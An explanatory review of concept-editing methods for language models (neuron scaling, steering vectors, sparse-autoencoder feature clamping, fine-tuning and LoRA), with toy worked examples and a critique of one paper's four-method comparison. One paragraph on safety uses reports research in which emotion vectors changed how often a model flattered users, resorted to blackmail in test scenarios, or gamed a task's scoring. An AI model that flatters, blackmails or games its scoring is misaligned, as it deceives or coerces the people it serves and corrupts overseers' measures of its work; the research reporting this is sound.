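# Concept editing in language models: how the methods work and how far theory can compare them

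## What is concept editing, and how does it differ from correcting a fact?

Concept editing controls what a language model writes by changing the model itself instead of the prompt. It strengthens, weakens, removes or replaces a chosen concept, such as anger, formality or toxicity. The edit alters either the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) or the internal activity those weights produce while the model runs. Concept editing is part of a wider field, model editing, which covers any attempt to change one targeted aspect of a trained model's behaviour and leave the rest as it was.

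*Towards a Unified Paradigm of Concept Editing in Large Language Models* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. The researchers gave Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, a short prompt about discovering an old family photo album that ended with the words "You feel". Without any editing, the model wrote about feeling excited and curious, and about wondering who the people in the pictures were. The researchers then strengthened the concept of "anger" in four ways and ran the same prompt again.

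One edit used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the model's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Turning up the "anger" direction made the narrator "angry and frustrated" that the parents had never shared the album. Another edit added a steering vector, a fixed direction inserted during generation. The resulting text described "a strong emotion" and a memory of certain words and their tone, which may or may not indicate anger. When the team scaled up the neurons that contribute most to the word "anger", the text about excitement and curiosity reappeared almost word for word. After fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, the narrator felt a warm sense of connection to the people in the photos.

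Only the text produced with the sparse autoencoder reads as plainly angry. One illustrative prompt is little evidence about the methods in general, but the four edits aimed at the same concept gave quite different results. Later sections examine the theory meant to explain such differences.

### What there is to edit

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. For every token it holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers (Llama-3-8B has 32). Each layer adds something to it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step as

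hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the token's vector after layer l. The term aₗ comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and mₗ comes from the feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. The vector h is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. Because each layer only adds to the stream, whatever is added at one layer remains at all later layers unless one of them cancels it.

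The feed-forward network has an inside of its own. It first computes the activities of a large set of intermediate units, the neurons, and then multiplies them by an output matrix W:

m = Wn = n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + n₃w₃ + …

Each neuron j corresponds to one column of the matrix, the vector wⱼ, and its activity nⱼ sets how much of that vector is added to the residual stream. An edit can change the activities, change the columns, or add a vector to h directly. All three change the residual stream, and researchers write this injected change as Δh.

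The usual explanation for why adding a vector makes text angrier, and not just noisier, is that models represent many concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea's popularity to a 2013 discovery that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", so one fixed vector takes a masculine word to its feminine counterpart.

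Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) use a version of the same arithmetic in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. The team, at Anthropic, had the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the residual stream over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The resulting "angry" vector most strongly promotes tokens such as "anger", "rage" and "fury".

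The linear representation hypothesis has a strong form, that every feature a network uses is a direction, and a weak form, that some are. The strong form is false. Lee and colleagues list several counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle. The weak form is nearly impossible to refute, because a failure with one concept doesn't rule out the others. Whether a concept appears linear also depends on how it is defined. In a model trained on the board game Othello, a linear readout of whether a disc was black or white reached only 62–75% accuracy, while a readout of "mine" against "yours" reached 99%. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that there is a family of hypotheses, which differ in the representations they treat as the same. Concept editing needs only a usable direction for the concept being edited, in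 the particular model and layer where the edit is made.

### How researchers edit and test a fact

Fact editing is older than concept editing and supplied much of its vocabulary. Meng and colleagues treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). Their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one feed-forward output matrix in a middle layer so that the internal vector for "Space Needle" retrieves "Paris" instead of "Seattle", while disturbing the matrix's other associations as little as possible. A successor, MEMIT, inserts hundreds or thousands of facts at once.

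Yao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Large Language Models*, give the standard definition of success. An edit comes as an input and a desired output. Around it lies a scope of equivalent inputs, such as rephrasings, whose answers should change too, and everything outside the scope should stay put. Three tests follow:

- Reliability is the share of edited prompts on which the model gives the new answer.
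- Generalisation is the same share on rewordings of those prompts.
- Locality is the share of unrelated prompts on which the model's answer has not moved.

Any one of these measures alone can mislead badly. On CounterFact, a dataset of deliberately false facts, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned the layer that ROME edits in the model GPT-J and got 99.90% reliability and 97.53% generalisation. But locality was 1.02%, which means the model changed its answer to nearly everything else as it learned the new facts. On the same tests, ROME scored 99.80% for reliability, 86.63% for generalisation and 93.61% for locality. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) still uses these measures. It reports 99.35%, 46.71% and 95.91% for ROME on CounterFact with the smaller GPT2-XL, so the edits missed more than half of the rewordings.

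All three tests assume that someone can write the right answer in advance, which is easy for "Where is the Space Needle?" but not for "make this angrier."

### Where a fact ends and a concept begins

Han and colleagues argue that fact editors are unsuited to editing concepts, because a concept is a synthesis of knowledge that no list of separate facts can fully capture. One could edit the model to complete the photo-album prompt with anger, then do the same for a prompt about a favourite breakfast, but there would always be more prompts to cover.

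The consequences of a fact are hard to list too, so this difference does not cleanly separate facts from concepts. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots. Both could be American, both Canadian, or both from somewhere else, and the edit does not settle which. A model that learns that some animal is a vertebrate should revise the probability that it is venomous, but nobody can say by how much. Philosophers call this problem belief revision and have worked on it for decades without agreeing on a solution.

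A narrower difference remains. We can write out a request to change a fact in full, as a prompt and its new answer, even if we can't list all the consequences, but we can only give examples of a change to a concept.

Concept edits also have a wider scope than fact edits. The location of the Space Needle bears on very few prompts, so almost any other prompt can test locality. Anger can affect the continuation of almost any prompt, so locality for an anger edit has to mean that topic, grammar and knowledge stay the same when the tone changes, which is much harder to score. Concepts also come in degrees, and a concept edit therefore has an edit strength, a number that scales it. The Space Needle's location does not come in degrees, although a model can be more or less confident that the building is in Paris.

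Moral judgements are a good test of the boundary between editing a concept and correcting a fact. In *CounterMoral*, Ripa and Davies (2026) wrote them as facts. For example, "cheating on an exam" demonstrates "dishonesty", which an edit should change to "creativity". They wrote 1,200 such edits across four ethical theories and applied them to GPT2-XL. ROME scored perfectly on the exact wording. Its score fell to 0.27 when they reworded the action, but only to 0.79 when they reworded just the linking verb. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a low-rank addition to a weight matrix, scored 0.86 and 0.93 on the same two rewordings.

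Ripa and Davies offer two explanations for the gap. The simpler one, which accounts for most of it, is that ROME ties its update to the words of the subject, here the action, so a reworded action no longer triggers it. Two other fact editors, which leave the weights unchanged, scored 0.75 and 0.81 on reworded actions. The other explanation is that moral reasoning may be spread more widely through a model's weights than factual knowledge is. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the edited model has become more lenient about dishonesty in general. Each edit changes one verdict on one action, so it is still a factual kind of edit, even though its subject is moral.

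Writing style, by contrast, counts as a concept for the purposes of editing. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) represents a user's style as a vector and adds it to the model's activity with an adjustable coefficient, just as one would add anger. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) treats 36 stylistic preferences the same way.

Concept editing and fact correction therefore differ in what is requested and how the edit is tested. These cases don't show that models store facts and concepts by different mechanisms, and the same methods can be used for both. Scaling neurons, one of the four edits in the photo-album example, began as a technique for factual knowledge.

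### Two meanings of the term

"Editing a concept" has a second meaning in the literature. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) uses it to mean changing what a concept's name refers to. The paper's benchmark, ConceptEdit, contains 452 concepts with their definitions and 8,767 instances. Each edit replaces a concept's definition with that of another concept. For example, "publisher" would no longer be defined as a company that prints and distributes books or other media. The benchmark applies the three usual tests and adds two more. Concept Consistency measures whether the edited model's written definition is closer in meaning to the new definition or the original. Instance Change checks whether the model still classifies instances such as Victoria University Press as publishers.

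Instance Change detects failures that reliability misses. In LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, fine-tuning achieved 100% reliability on the new definitions but changed fewer than 1% of the instance links, so the model still classified nearly all examples as before. ROME had a reliability of about 92% but changed roughly a third of the links. Researchers still use ConceptEdit to benchmark methods that edit weights, as in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026).

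That work concerns the meaning of "publisher" in a model. The photo-album edit changes how much anger the text expresses, not what "anger" means. From here on, "concept editing" means only controlling a concept's expression.

### What people want it for

Han and colleagues name personalisation, fairness and safety as the aims, and each has a recent application.

*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) personalises a model by building one steering vector per user from past chats. When a user asks for a revision ("make it shorter", "show the derivation"), the method subtracts the model's activity during the first reply from its activity during the revised reply. Averaging these differences over many sessions should remove the effects of particular topics and leave a direction for what this user tends to want. In a test with 40 simulated users of the model Qwen3-8B, on topics absent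 from the earlier chats, the best version raised the Elo rating (a score computed from pairwise contests) from 1364 to 1605. One language model played the users and another judged the replies on their behalf, so the result still needs testing with people.

The fairness case concerns hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that instructions against bias worked in simple tests but failed once the prompt contained realistic detail, such as a company's description of its culture. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. Karvonen and Marks found directions for race and gender in the model's activity and, during each run, moved the activity along them to the midpoint between the groups. This usually reduced the gap to below 1% and never left it above 2.5%.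 The result is more convincing because the researchers derived the directions from a synthetic dataset and tested them on real résumés. Most models' performance fell only slightly, though Gemma-3 models lost between 1 and 3.7% on a test of general knowledge.

Safety researchers often edit a concept as an experiment, to test how it affects a model's behavior. Sofroniew and colleagues used their emotion vectors to show that emotion representations influence how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 flatters users, resorts to blackmail in test scenarios, or games a task's scoring instead of doing the task. The same vectors shifted the model's stated choices between activities. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity raised its Elo rating by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303.

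### What a rigorous comparison would have to deliver

New methods have appeared faster than explanations of them, and several groups have criticized this. Han and colleagues found no common theoretical framework for understanding or comparing the existing methods. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that researchers study fine-tuning, LoRA and steering in isolation, each under its own assumptions and evaluation protocol, which hinders rigorous comparison. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) argue that most work on steering is empirical and relies on rules of thumb without guarantees. All three groups also propose their own theories, so they had some reason to present the gap as wide. Their theories are of different kinds, so it helps to distinguish the things a theory might establish.

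It might establish an equivalence, meaning the conditions under which two edits inject the same Δh for every input. Xu and colleagues write fine-tuning, LoRA and steering vectors as cases of a single formula,

h′ = (W + m₁ΔW)h + (b + m₂Δb)

where W and b are the original weight matrix and constant term of some step in the model, ΔW and Δb are the edits to them, and m₁ and m₂ are edit strengths. A steering vector changes only the constant term b. That is a useful common notation, but it falls short of an equivalence. The contribution of ΔW varies with the input h, and that of Δb does not.

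A theory might also prove a ranking under stated assumptions, as Gaintseva and colleagues do for removing a concept. They consider every affine edit (multiply by a matrix, add a constant) that leaves no linear correlation between the model's activity and the concept. They prove that the common method of subtracting the activity's component along the steering vector alters the activity least among these edits, provided that the activity has zero mean and unit covariance. The proof doesn't cover the method when real activity breaks those conditions. It also doesn't show whether altering the activity least produces better text.

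Finally, a theory might predict side effects before the model generates any text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives how the probability of each next token changes as an edit gets stronger, including a range of strengths where off-target words are already becoming less likely while words for the target concept are still becoming more likely. Xu and colleagues approach the same problem by splitting an edit's effect into preference, the model's tendency towards a concept, and utility, its ability to produce coherent text that does the task. For example, a model that praises the food in a restaurant review and one that condemns it differ in preference but can have equal utility. A model that writes "food food wonderful ???" has lost utility, and a judge who scores only the finished text may no longer be able to tell that its preference for praise increased.

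## How does each kind of edit change the model's computation?

Every method described here adds a vector Δh to the residual stream. The methods differ in how they determine Δh and in whether it stays the same across tokens. Real residual streams have thousands of entries, so the arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy model with two entries.

Let the residual stream hold two numbers and the feed-forward layer three neurons. The output matrix W has rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Reading down its columns, neuron 1 adds multiples of (1, 0), neuron 2 adds multiples of (0, 1), and neuron 3 adds multiples of (1, 1). On some input the activities n are 2, 1 and 0.1, so the layer adds

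Wn = 2(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) + 0.1(1, 1) = (2.1, 1.1)

Assume the stream was at zero before this layer, which makes h = (2.1, 1.1) afterwards. The concept to strengthen is anger.

### Neuron editing

Neuron editing finds the neurons that most raise the probability of a chosen word, then multiplies their activity. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) devised this search in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* to study facts. In BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, they looked for the neurons that raise the probability of "Dublin" in "The capital of Ireland is __". Han and colleagues apply the same search to concepts, using a concept word as the target instead of a fact's answer. For prompts like the photo-album one, the target word is "anger".

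Picking the most active neurons would be simpler, but it works badly, because many neurons are active whatever the text is about. When Dai and colleagues tried it as a baseline, doubling the chosen neurons slightly lowered the probability of the right answer. Their own score for neuron j is

Attr(j) = n̄ⱼ ∫₀¹ P′(αn̄ⱼ) dα

Here n̄ⱼ is the neuron's actual activity on the prompt, P is the probability of the target word as a function of that activity, and P′ is the slope of P. In words: set the neuron to zero, raise it gradually to its actual activity, and add up the slopes along the way. With everything else in the model held fixed, the integral has a simple value,

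Attr(j) = P(n̄ⱼ) − P(0)

which is the probability the target word would lose if someone switched the neuron off.

Suppose that in the toy model the probability of "anger" is σ(x), where x is the first coordinate of h and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With neuron 1 off, x is 0.1 and the probability is 0.525. With neuron 1 at its actual activity, x is 2.1 and the probability is 0.891, so the neuron scores 0.366. Multiplying the activity by the slope at the actual activity gives only 0.194, because the curve is flatter there than at lower activities. Dai and colleagues approximate the integral with a sum of 20 steps, which gives 0.358. Neuron 2 scores zero because it adds nothing to the first coordinate, and neuron 3 scores 0.010.

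A threshold then removes low-scoring neurons. Han and colleagues keep neurons that score more than a tenth of the maximum, which in the toy model leaves only neuron 1. Some neurons score highly on a prompt only because of its grammar or wording, so both teams also require a neuron to pass the threshold on many prompts. Dai and colleagues adjusted this requirement until each relation had two to five neurons on average, while Han and colleagues kept 400 to 500 per emotion. This difference is not evidence that emotions are spread over more neurons than relations, because both teams chose their counts and their models differ greatly in size.

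The edit multiplies each selected activity by a number β:

Δh = (β − 1) Σ nⱼwⱼ

where the sum runs over the selected neurons. Doubling neuron 1 injects (2, 0). The editor stores only a list of neurons and the value of β. The injection depends on the current input through nⱼ, and a neuron that is silent on some token injects nothing there, however large β is.

### Steering vectors

For a steering vector, the editor runs the model on texts that express the concept and on texts that don't, records the residual stream at one layer, and subtracts the averages:

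v = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it

If angry texts average (1.4, 2.1) in the toy model and other texts (1.4, 1.1), then v = (0, 1). During generation the model adds this vector at the chosen layer with some strength s, so

Δh = sv

With s = 2, the edit adds (0, 2) at every token of every prompt, and the editor has to store only v and s. The effect on the text still varies, because the later layers combine this constant shift with whatever else is in the stream.

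In the toy model, this edit doesn't change the probability of the word "anger", which depends only on the first coordinate. Real methods can differ in the same way. Neuron attribution finds whatever raises the probability of one word, while difference in means finds whatever separates two sets of texts. That may include words other than "anger" and accidental differences between the sets, such as text length.

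Methods called "difference in means" also differ in several ways. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, record the stream at the last token of the user's message, before the model answers, and rescale the result to length 1. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, let the model answer first and sort the answers by whether they show the desired trait. They record the output of each attention or feed-forward block instead of the stream, and average it over all the tokens of each answer. Two researchers can both report a strength of 2 but inject very different amounts, and readers can't compare those amounts unless the researchers also report the lengths of their vectors.

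### Editing a feature of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the residual stream into a long list of feature activities c, and a decoder, which turns the list back into an approximation ĥ of the stream:

c = ReLU(Eh + b₁)

ĥ = Dc + b₂

E and D are matrices, b₁ and b₂ are constant terms, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of D is the direction fⱼ of one feature. Training pushes ĥ close to h while keeping most activities at zero. To edit a concept, researchers encode the stream, set the activity of the concept's feature to a constant C (called clamping), and decode.

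In the toy autoencoder, an "anger" feature has direction (0.6, 0.8), a second feature has direction (1, 0), and the constant terms are zero. If the encoder assigns them activities of 1 and 1.4, raising the anger feature's activity from 1 to 5 adds the vector 4(0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 3.2).

That is only the intended part of the edit. The decoder is approximate. Before anyone changes a feature, it returns

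ĥ = 1(0.6, 0.8) + 1.4(1, 0) = (2.0, 0.8)

whereas the true stream is (2.1, 1.1). The difference, e = h − ĥ = (0.1, 0.3), is the reconstruction error. If the model carries on with the decoded vector in place of h, it loses e, and the full injection is

Δh = (C − cⱼ)fⱼ − e = (2.3, 2.9)

The −e term is present even if C equals the feature's current activity, in which case the edit changes no feature.

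The remedy is to compute e before the edit and add it back after decoding, as Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) do at every token in *Steering LLMs?*. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) treats this correction as optional. Han and colleagues' formulas are slightly inconsistent here. Their editing step outputs the reconstruction without e, but the Δh they give for it is only the change in the feature's activity times its direction. That is correct if e is added back. Otherwise, their measurements of the edit include the effect of losing e.

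Adding the error back also simplifies the arithmetic, because everything except the chosen feature cancels:

h′ = ĥ + (C − cⱼ)fⱼ + (h − ĥ) = h + (C − cⱼ)fⱼ

With the ReLU encoder above, an efficient program needs only one row of E, which it uses to compute the feature's current activity, and one column of D.

The injection depends on the input here too, but in the opposite way to neuron editing. The more active the feature already is, the less the edit adds. If the target is 5, a feature that has reached 7 by itself drops to 5, which weakens the concept. *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, therefore includes a variant that leaves the feature unchanged when its activity exceeds the target.

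For its main results, however, *AxBench* skips the encoder and adds a multiple of fⱼ directly to the stream. *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), a study of sycophancy, does the same. This version has no reconstruction error and adds the same vector on every input. It is a steering vector whose direction comes from an autoencoder's dictionary. Papers call both versions SAE steering, so readers have to check the formula to know which one produced a result.

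The dictionary's features have no labels, so researchers must find the right one before they can edit it. Han and colleagues score every feature that is active on a prompt by multiplying its activity by its effect on the target word. They use a single slope here instead of 20 because they found that the longer sum changed little and took much more computation. They then set each of the ten highest-scoring features, one at a time, to a very large value such as 100. This makes the decoded vector almost entirely that one feature, and the model starts repeating a word. If the word is "anger", they have found the anger feature. Over 100 sentences, the right feature was among the top ten 79.8% of the time.

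Jørgensen and Hansen instead get their labels from people, using tags such as "baseball" from posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. For each tag, they look for the feature whose activity best predicts it. They also tune C separately for each feature, trying values from 100 to 575 and generating 20 responses at each value.

### Fine-tuning one matrix, and LoRA

Fine-tuning needs no search for a neuron, direction or feature. The editor collects texts that express the concept, and training adjusts the weights to make such texts more probable. Han and colleagues froze everything except the output matrix W of one feed-forward layer. They trained it on 1,200 texts per emotion, many of them written by GPT-4. If training changes W by ΔW, then

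Δh = ΔW n

Han and colleagues remark that Δh is hard to specify for fine-tuning because the updates affect the whole network. This is true when training changes many layers, since the activities n then change too. But when training changes only one matrix, the formula is exact at that layer.

LoRA uses the same formula for Δh but restricts ΔW. It keeps W frozen and learns two thin matrices, B and A, with ΔW = BA. The editor chooses the rank r, which is the number of columns in B and of rows in A. This rank limits Δh to combinations of at most r directions.

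Xu and colleagues give the number of values each kind of edit has to store. In Llama-3-8B, the residual stream has 4,096 entries and each feed-forward layer has 14,336 neurons. Changing one output matrix in full therefore requires storing about 58.7 million values, while a rank-8 LoRA requires about 147,000 and a steering vector 4,096.

The smallest case, rank one, makes the dependence on the input easiest to see. Here ΔW = upᵀ, meaning that the entry in row i and column j is uᵢpⱼ, and

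Δh = u(p·n)

Sun and colleagues point out that the vector u sets the direction of the injected change, and the vector p determines which inputs trigger it. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, a study of image and video generators, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) describe a rank-one LoRA as a steering vector whose weight depends on the input.

In the toy model, setting u = (0, 1) and p = (1, 0, 0) changes one entry of W, so that neuron 1 now adds multiples of (1, 1) instead of (1, 0). On the input used so far, p·n = 2 and the injection is (0, 2), the same as the steering vector's, so testing on this input alone could not distinguish the two edits. On a second input, with activities 0.5, 2 and 1, the unedited layer produces (1.5, 3) and the weight change injects only (0, 0.5).

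The table shows each edit applied to both inputs. For the second input, we assume the encoder sets the anger feature to 3 and the other feature to 0, so the reconstruction error is (−0.3, 0.6).

| Edit | Δh | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double neuron 1 | (β − 1)n₁w₁ | (2, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| Add the steering vector twice | sv | (0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Set the anger feature to 5, error added back | (C − cⱼ)fⱼ | (2.4, 3.2) | (1.2, 1.6) |
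| Set the anger feature to 5, error lost | (C − cⱼ)fⱼ − e | (2.3, 2.9) | (1.5, 1.0) |
| Rank-one weight change | u(p·n) | (0, 2) | (0, 0.5) |

On the second input, losing the reconstruction error shrinks the edit a little and changes its direction from mostly along the second coordinate to mostly along the first.

Sun and colleagues compute u and p from a steering vector v instead of training them. They measure how closely each neuron's average contribution lines up with v, then add a multiple of v to the column of each neuron that reaches a threshold. If v = (0, 1) and average activities are positive, neuron 1's column would stay the same because it is perpendicular to v. Neuron 2's would change most, and neuron 3's somewhat less. The method makes a rank-one change to W that acts mainly through neurons that already push along v.

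### What it takes to make an edit

Han and colleagues report that computing a steering vector from 200 texts took 25 seconds on the 8-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning took up to half an hour, as did locating neurons from 100 texts. They count no time for the autoencoder because they downloaded a public one. If a model has no public autoencoder, someone would first have to train one, and the team gives the shortage of open autoencoders as one reason they tested only two models.

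Choosing the strength of an edit also requires data. Han and colleagues used a quarter of their texts to find neurons, features and vectors, another quarter to choose the strengths β, s and C, and the remaining half for testing. When choosing these strengths, they checked for repeated words and sentences, and for high perplexity, which means a language model assigns the text a low probability. The strictness of these checks affects how strong an edit can be, and therefore any comparison between methods.

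### What it costs to run

Adding a stored vector adds almost no computation or delay. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) estimates the extra computation on Llama2-7B at about 0.00003%, and *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) measured negligible delay on two Gemma-2 models for both difference in means and a direction taken from an autoencoder. A weight edit adds no computation, and neither does LoRA once BA is added to W.

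Han and colleagues also call the computational overhead of encoding and decoding negligible, which is harder to accept. Their autoencoder for Llama-3-8B has 131,072 features, 32 times the width of the residual stream. Its encoder alone contains about 537 million weights, roughly 7% as many as the model, and every token must pass through it. The one-row shortcut avoids most of this computation, but only if the edit adds the reconstruction error back.

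Edits made while the model runs also cause practical problems that don't show up in a count of operations. Software for serving models quickly is usually built for a fixed sequence of computations. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes adding vectors inside vLLM, a widely used serving program, which cut experiments from several hours to tens of minutes. But when vLLM recomputes its stored results for earlier tokens, it leaves out the edit, so a researcher who overlooks this would be measuring a model that is only partly steered.

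### Whether the edit can ship inside the weights

Neuron editing can be done by changing the model's weights. Multiplying a neuron's activity by β has the same effect as multiplying its column of W by β, so doubling neuron 1's activity is equivalent to replacing its column (1, 0) with (2, 0) in the model file. Dai and colleagues also updated facts by subtracting the old answer's word vector from the relevant columns and adding eight times the new answer's word vector.

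Building a steering vector into a model requires a constant term to hold it because, as Glass and colleagues note, a constant offset cannot be absorbed into a weight matrix. Llama-3-8B has no such term in its feed-forward output. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) adds one to Qwen models by defining a new kind of layer with one extra trainable vector, so anyone who runs the model needs the modified layer code as well as the weights.

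Glass and colleagues choose a different edit that does fit in the matrix,

W′ = W + a ddᵀW

where d is the concept's direction at length 1 and a is the strength. This amplifies whatever the layer already adds along d, so it can't introduce a concept that is absent. To make answers shorter, they took d from the contrast between prompts that invite long answers and prompts that ask for a very brief one. The average answer across five models fell from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens.

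Setting an autoencoder feature to a constant is the hardest edit to build into the model's weights. The encoder's ReLU makes the vector this edit adds a nonlinear function of the stream, so no fixed change to W can reproduce it on all inputs. *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses an autoencoder to make a different edit, which is permanent. It scales each weight in the model's last layer by an amount determined by the feature's direction. Flovik has shown this only for image classifiers.

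### Whether anyone can undo it

Removing a steering vector, a feature clamp or a separate LoRA restores the original model exactly. Edits to the weights themselves are harder to undo. Someone who knows that a column was doubled can halve it, but Dai and colleagues erased whole relations by setting columns to zero, and no one can restore those columns without a copy of the original weights.

An edit can also stop working while it remains in the weights. Glass and colleagues fine-tuned their edited models on ordinary data to see whether the edits would last. In SOLAR-10.7B, the brevity edit had cut the average answer from 126.5 tokens to 72.1, and fine-tuning brought it back to 128.2. Yet across all their experiments, fine-tuning reversed only 0.4% of the weight change on average. The models had learned to compensate for the edit, so inspecting the weights would not have revealed that the behaviour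 had returned.

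## What did the neuron-level comparison of four methods find?

Han and colleagues ran all four kinds of edit on the same emotions and prompts, so their results can show whether differences in Δh affect the text a model writes. They also translated each edit into a list of neurons to see which methods resemble each other inside the model. They concluded that editing an autoencoder feature controls emotion most reliably, that such edits capture the concept while neuron edits capture only a pattern of words, and that the four methods form two distinct classes. Their tables only partly support these conclusions.

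### The experiment

Han and colleagues divide the four methods into two classes by where they intervene. They call neuron editing and fine-tuning indirect because both amount to changing the feed-forward layer's parameters, which affects the residual stream through that layer's output. They call setting a feature and adding a steering vector direct because both change the stream itself.

The researchers took 1,200 sentences from an existing dataset, 200 each for happiness, sadness, anger, fear, surprise and disgust, and had GPT-4 write another 1,200. They put each sentence, which describes a scenario, into several templates, for example by adding "You feel" at the end, and let the model continue. They used half of the 2,400 sentences for testing, about 200 prompts per emotion.

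The comparison covered Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B, a smaller open model from Google, with edits at a shallow, a middle and a deep layer of each. Counting from zero, these were layers 5, 20 and 30 of Llama's 32, and layers 5, 15 and 24 of Gemma's 26.

The team also used GPT-4 to rate the target emotion in the original and edited continuations, shown together, from 0 to 10. A language model's ratings of paired texts can depend on their order, so the team ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the scores. An edit counted as successful on a prompt if it raised the score. The team checked 80 judgements by hand in each of ten sets of results and agreed with GPT-4 on 91.75% of them.

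This measure records whether the emotion rose but not by how much, so a text that moves from 2 to 3 counts as much as one that moves from 2 to 9. It also has no clear baseline, because an edit that reworded the text at random would sometimes raise the score by chance, perhaps on nearly half the prompts. Han and colleagues report no control using random edits, so a success rate of 40% is hard to distinguish from no effect.

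### Labelling the features

Before editing, the researchers had to find a feature for each emotion. The usual way to label a feature is to collect many texts that activate it and ask a language model what they have in common, which requires a large corpus and a lot of computation. The researchers' method requires less, because they set the feature to an extreme value and use the word the model repeats as the label.

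The ranking that picks the candidate features needs adjusting when the target is several tokens long. A feature's activity at the end of the prompt has little influence on the later target tokens, so the slopes of their probabilities are close to zero. Han and colleagues therefore use the slope of the average log-probability. The slope of log P is the slope of P divided by P, so a low-probability token still contributes to the score.

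The researchers compared one of their labels with the result of the usual method. Feature 15538 in Gemma's layer 24 makes the model repeat "anger". They gave GPT-4 the Wikipedia sentences containing the 20 tokens on which this feature was most active. In one sentence Admetus angers the goddess Artemis, and in another Cain kills Abel out of jealousy. GPT-4 proposed the name "Emotional Intensity", with anger and rage as examples. The researchers count this as agreement, although GPT-4's label is clearly broader than theirs.

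The search found a feature for every emotion at Llama's layers 20 and 30 and at Gemma's layer 24. It found nothing at Llama's layer 5, and only a sadness feature at Gemma's layers 5 and 15. Han and colleagues infer that concepts have not fully formed in the shallow layers. But steering vectors succeeded on every test prompt at layer 5 of both models, so a usable direction for emotion exists there. The autoencoder may lack a matching feature, or the labelling method may miss it. A vector added at Llama's layer 5 passes through 26 more layers before the model chooses a word, so an extreme value there may not produce a recognisable word.

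### Success rates by layer

The table gives the percentage of test prompts on which each edit raised the target emotion. A dash means the team reported no result for the autoencoder.

| Model and layer | Neuron editing | Fine-tuning | Autoencoder feature | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 46.56 | 36.19 | 73.48 | 61.73 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | 34.48 | 25.62 | 97.54 | 82.76 |
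| Llama-3-8B, layer 5 | 37.93 | 38.91 | – | 100 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 24 | 48.28 | 26.60 | 95.57 | 47.29 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 15 | 45.32 | 26.11 | – | 98.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 5 | 45.81 | 33.50 | – | 100 |

The autoencoder feature beat the steering vector at all three layers where both have a result. At Llama's layer 30, where the paper also reports results by emotion, the feature did better on five of the six emotions. The exception was happiness, where the vector succeeded on 84% of prompts and the feature on 65%.

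Neuron editing and fine-tuning stay below 50% in every row of the table, within the range that random rewording might produce. In the breakdown by emotion, neuron editing exceeded 50% on happiness, sadness and fear, but reached at most 53.20%. Fine-tuning did worst on anger, at 15.27%. Han and colleagues suggest that their relatively simple dataset may partly explain fine-tuning's poor results, and they leave the method out of their test of word probabilities. They also trained only one matrix, so the results are weak evidence against fine-tuning in general.

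However, someone who wants an angrier model can choose the layer, so a fair comparison would let each method use its best one. Han and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their table includes the numbers needed for it. At their best layers, steering vectors reach 100% on both models, while features reach 97.54% on Llama and 95.57% on Gemma. The differences are about five and nine prompts out of some 200, which is too few to declare steering vectors better but enough to undercut the claim that features are the most reliable method. The table supports a narrower claim, that features work better in the middle and deep layers where the search can find them.

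The researchers also describe the feature edit as more stable because the vector's success rate drops sharply in deep layers. On Gemma, the vector's success rate falls from 98.52% at layer 15 to 47.29% at layer 24, but the feature edit has no layer 15 result to compare. On Llama, the feature edit lost 24 points between layers 20 and 30, while the vector lost 21.

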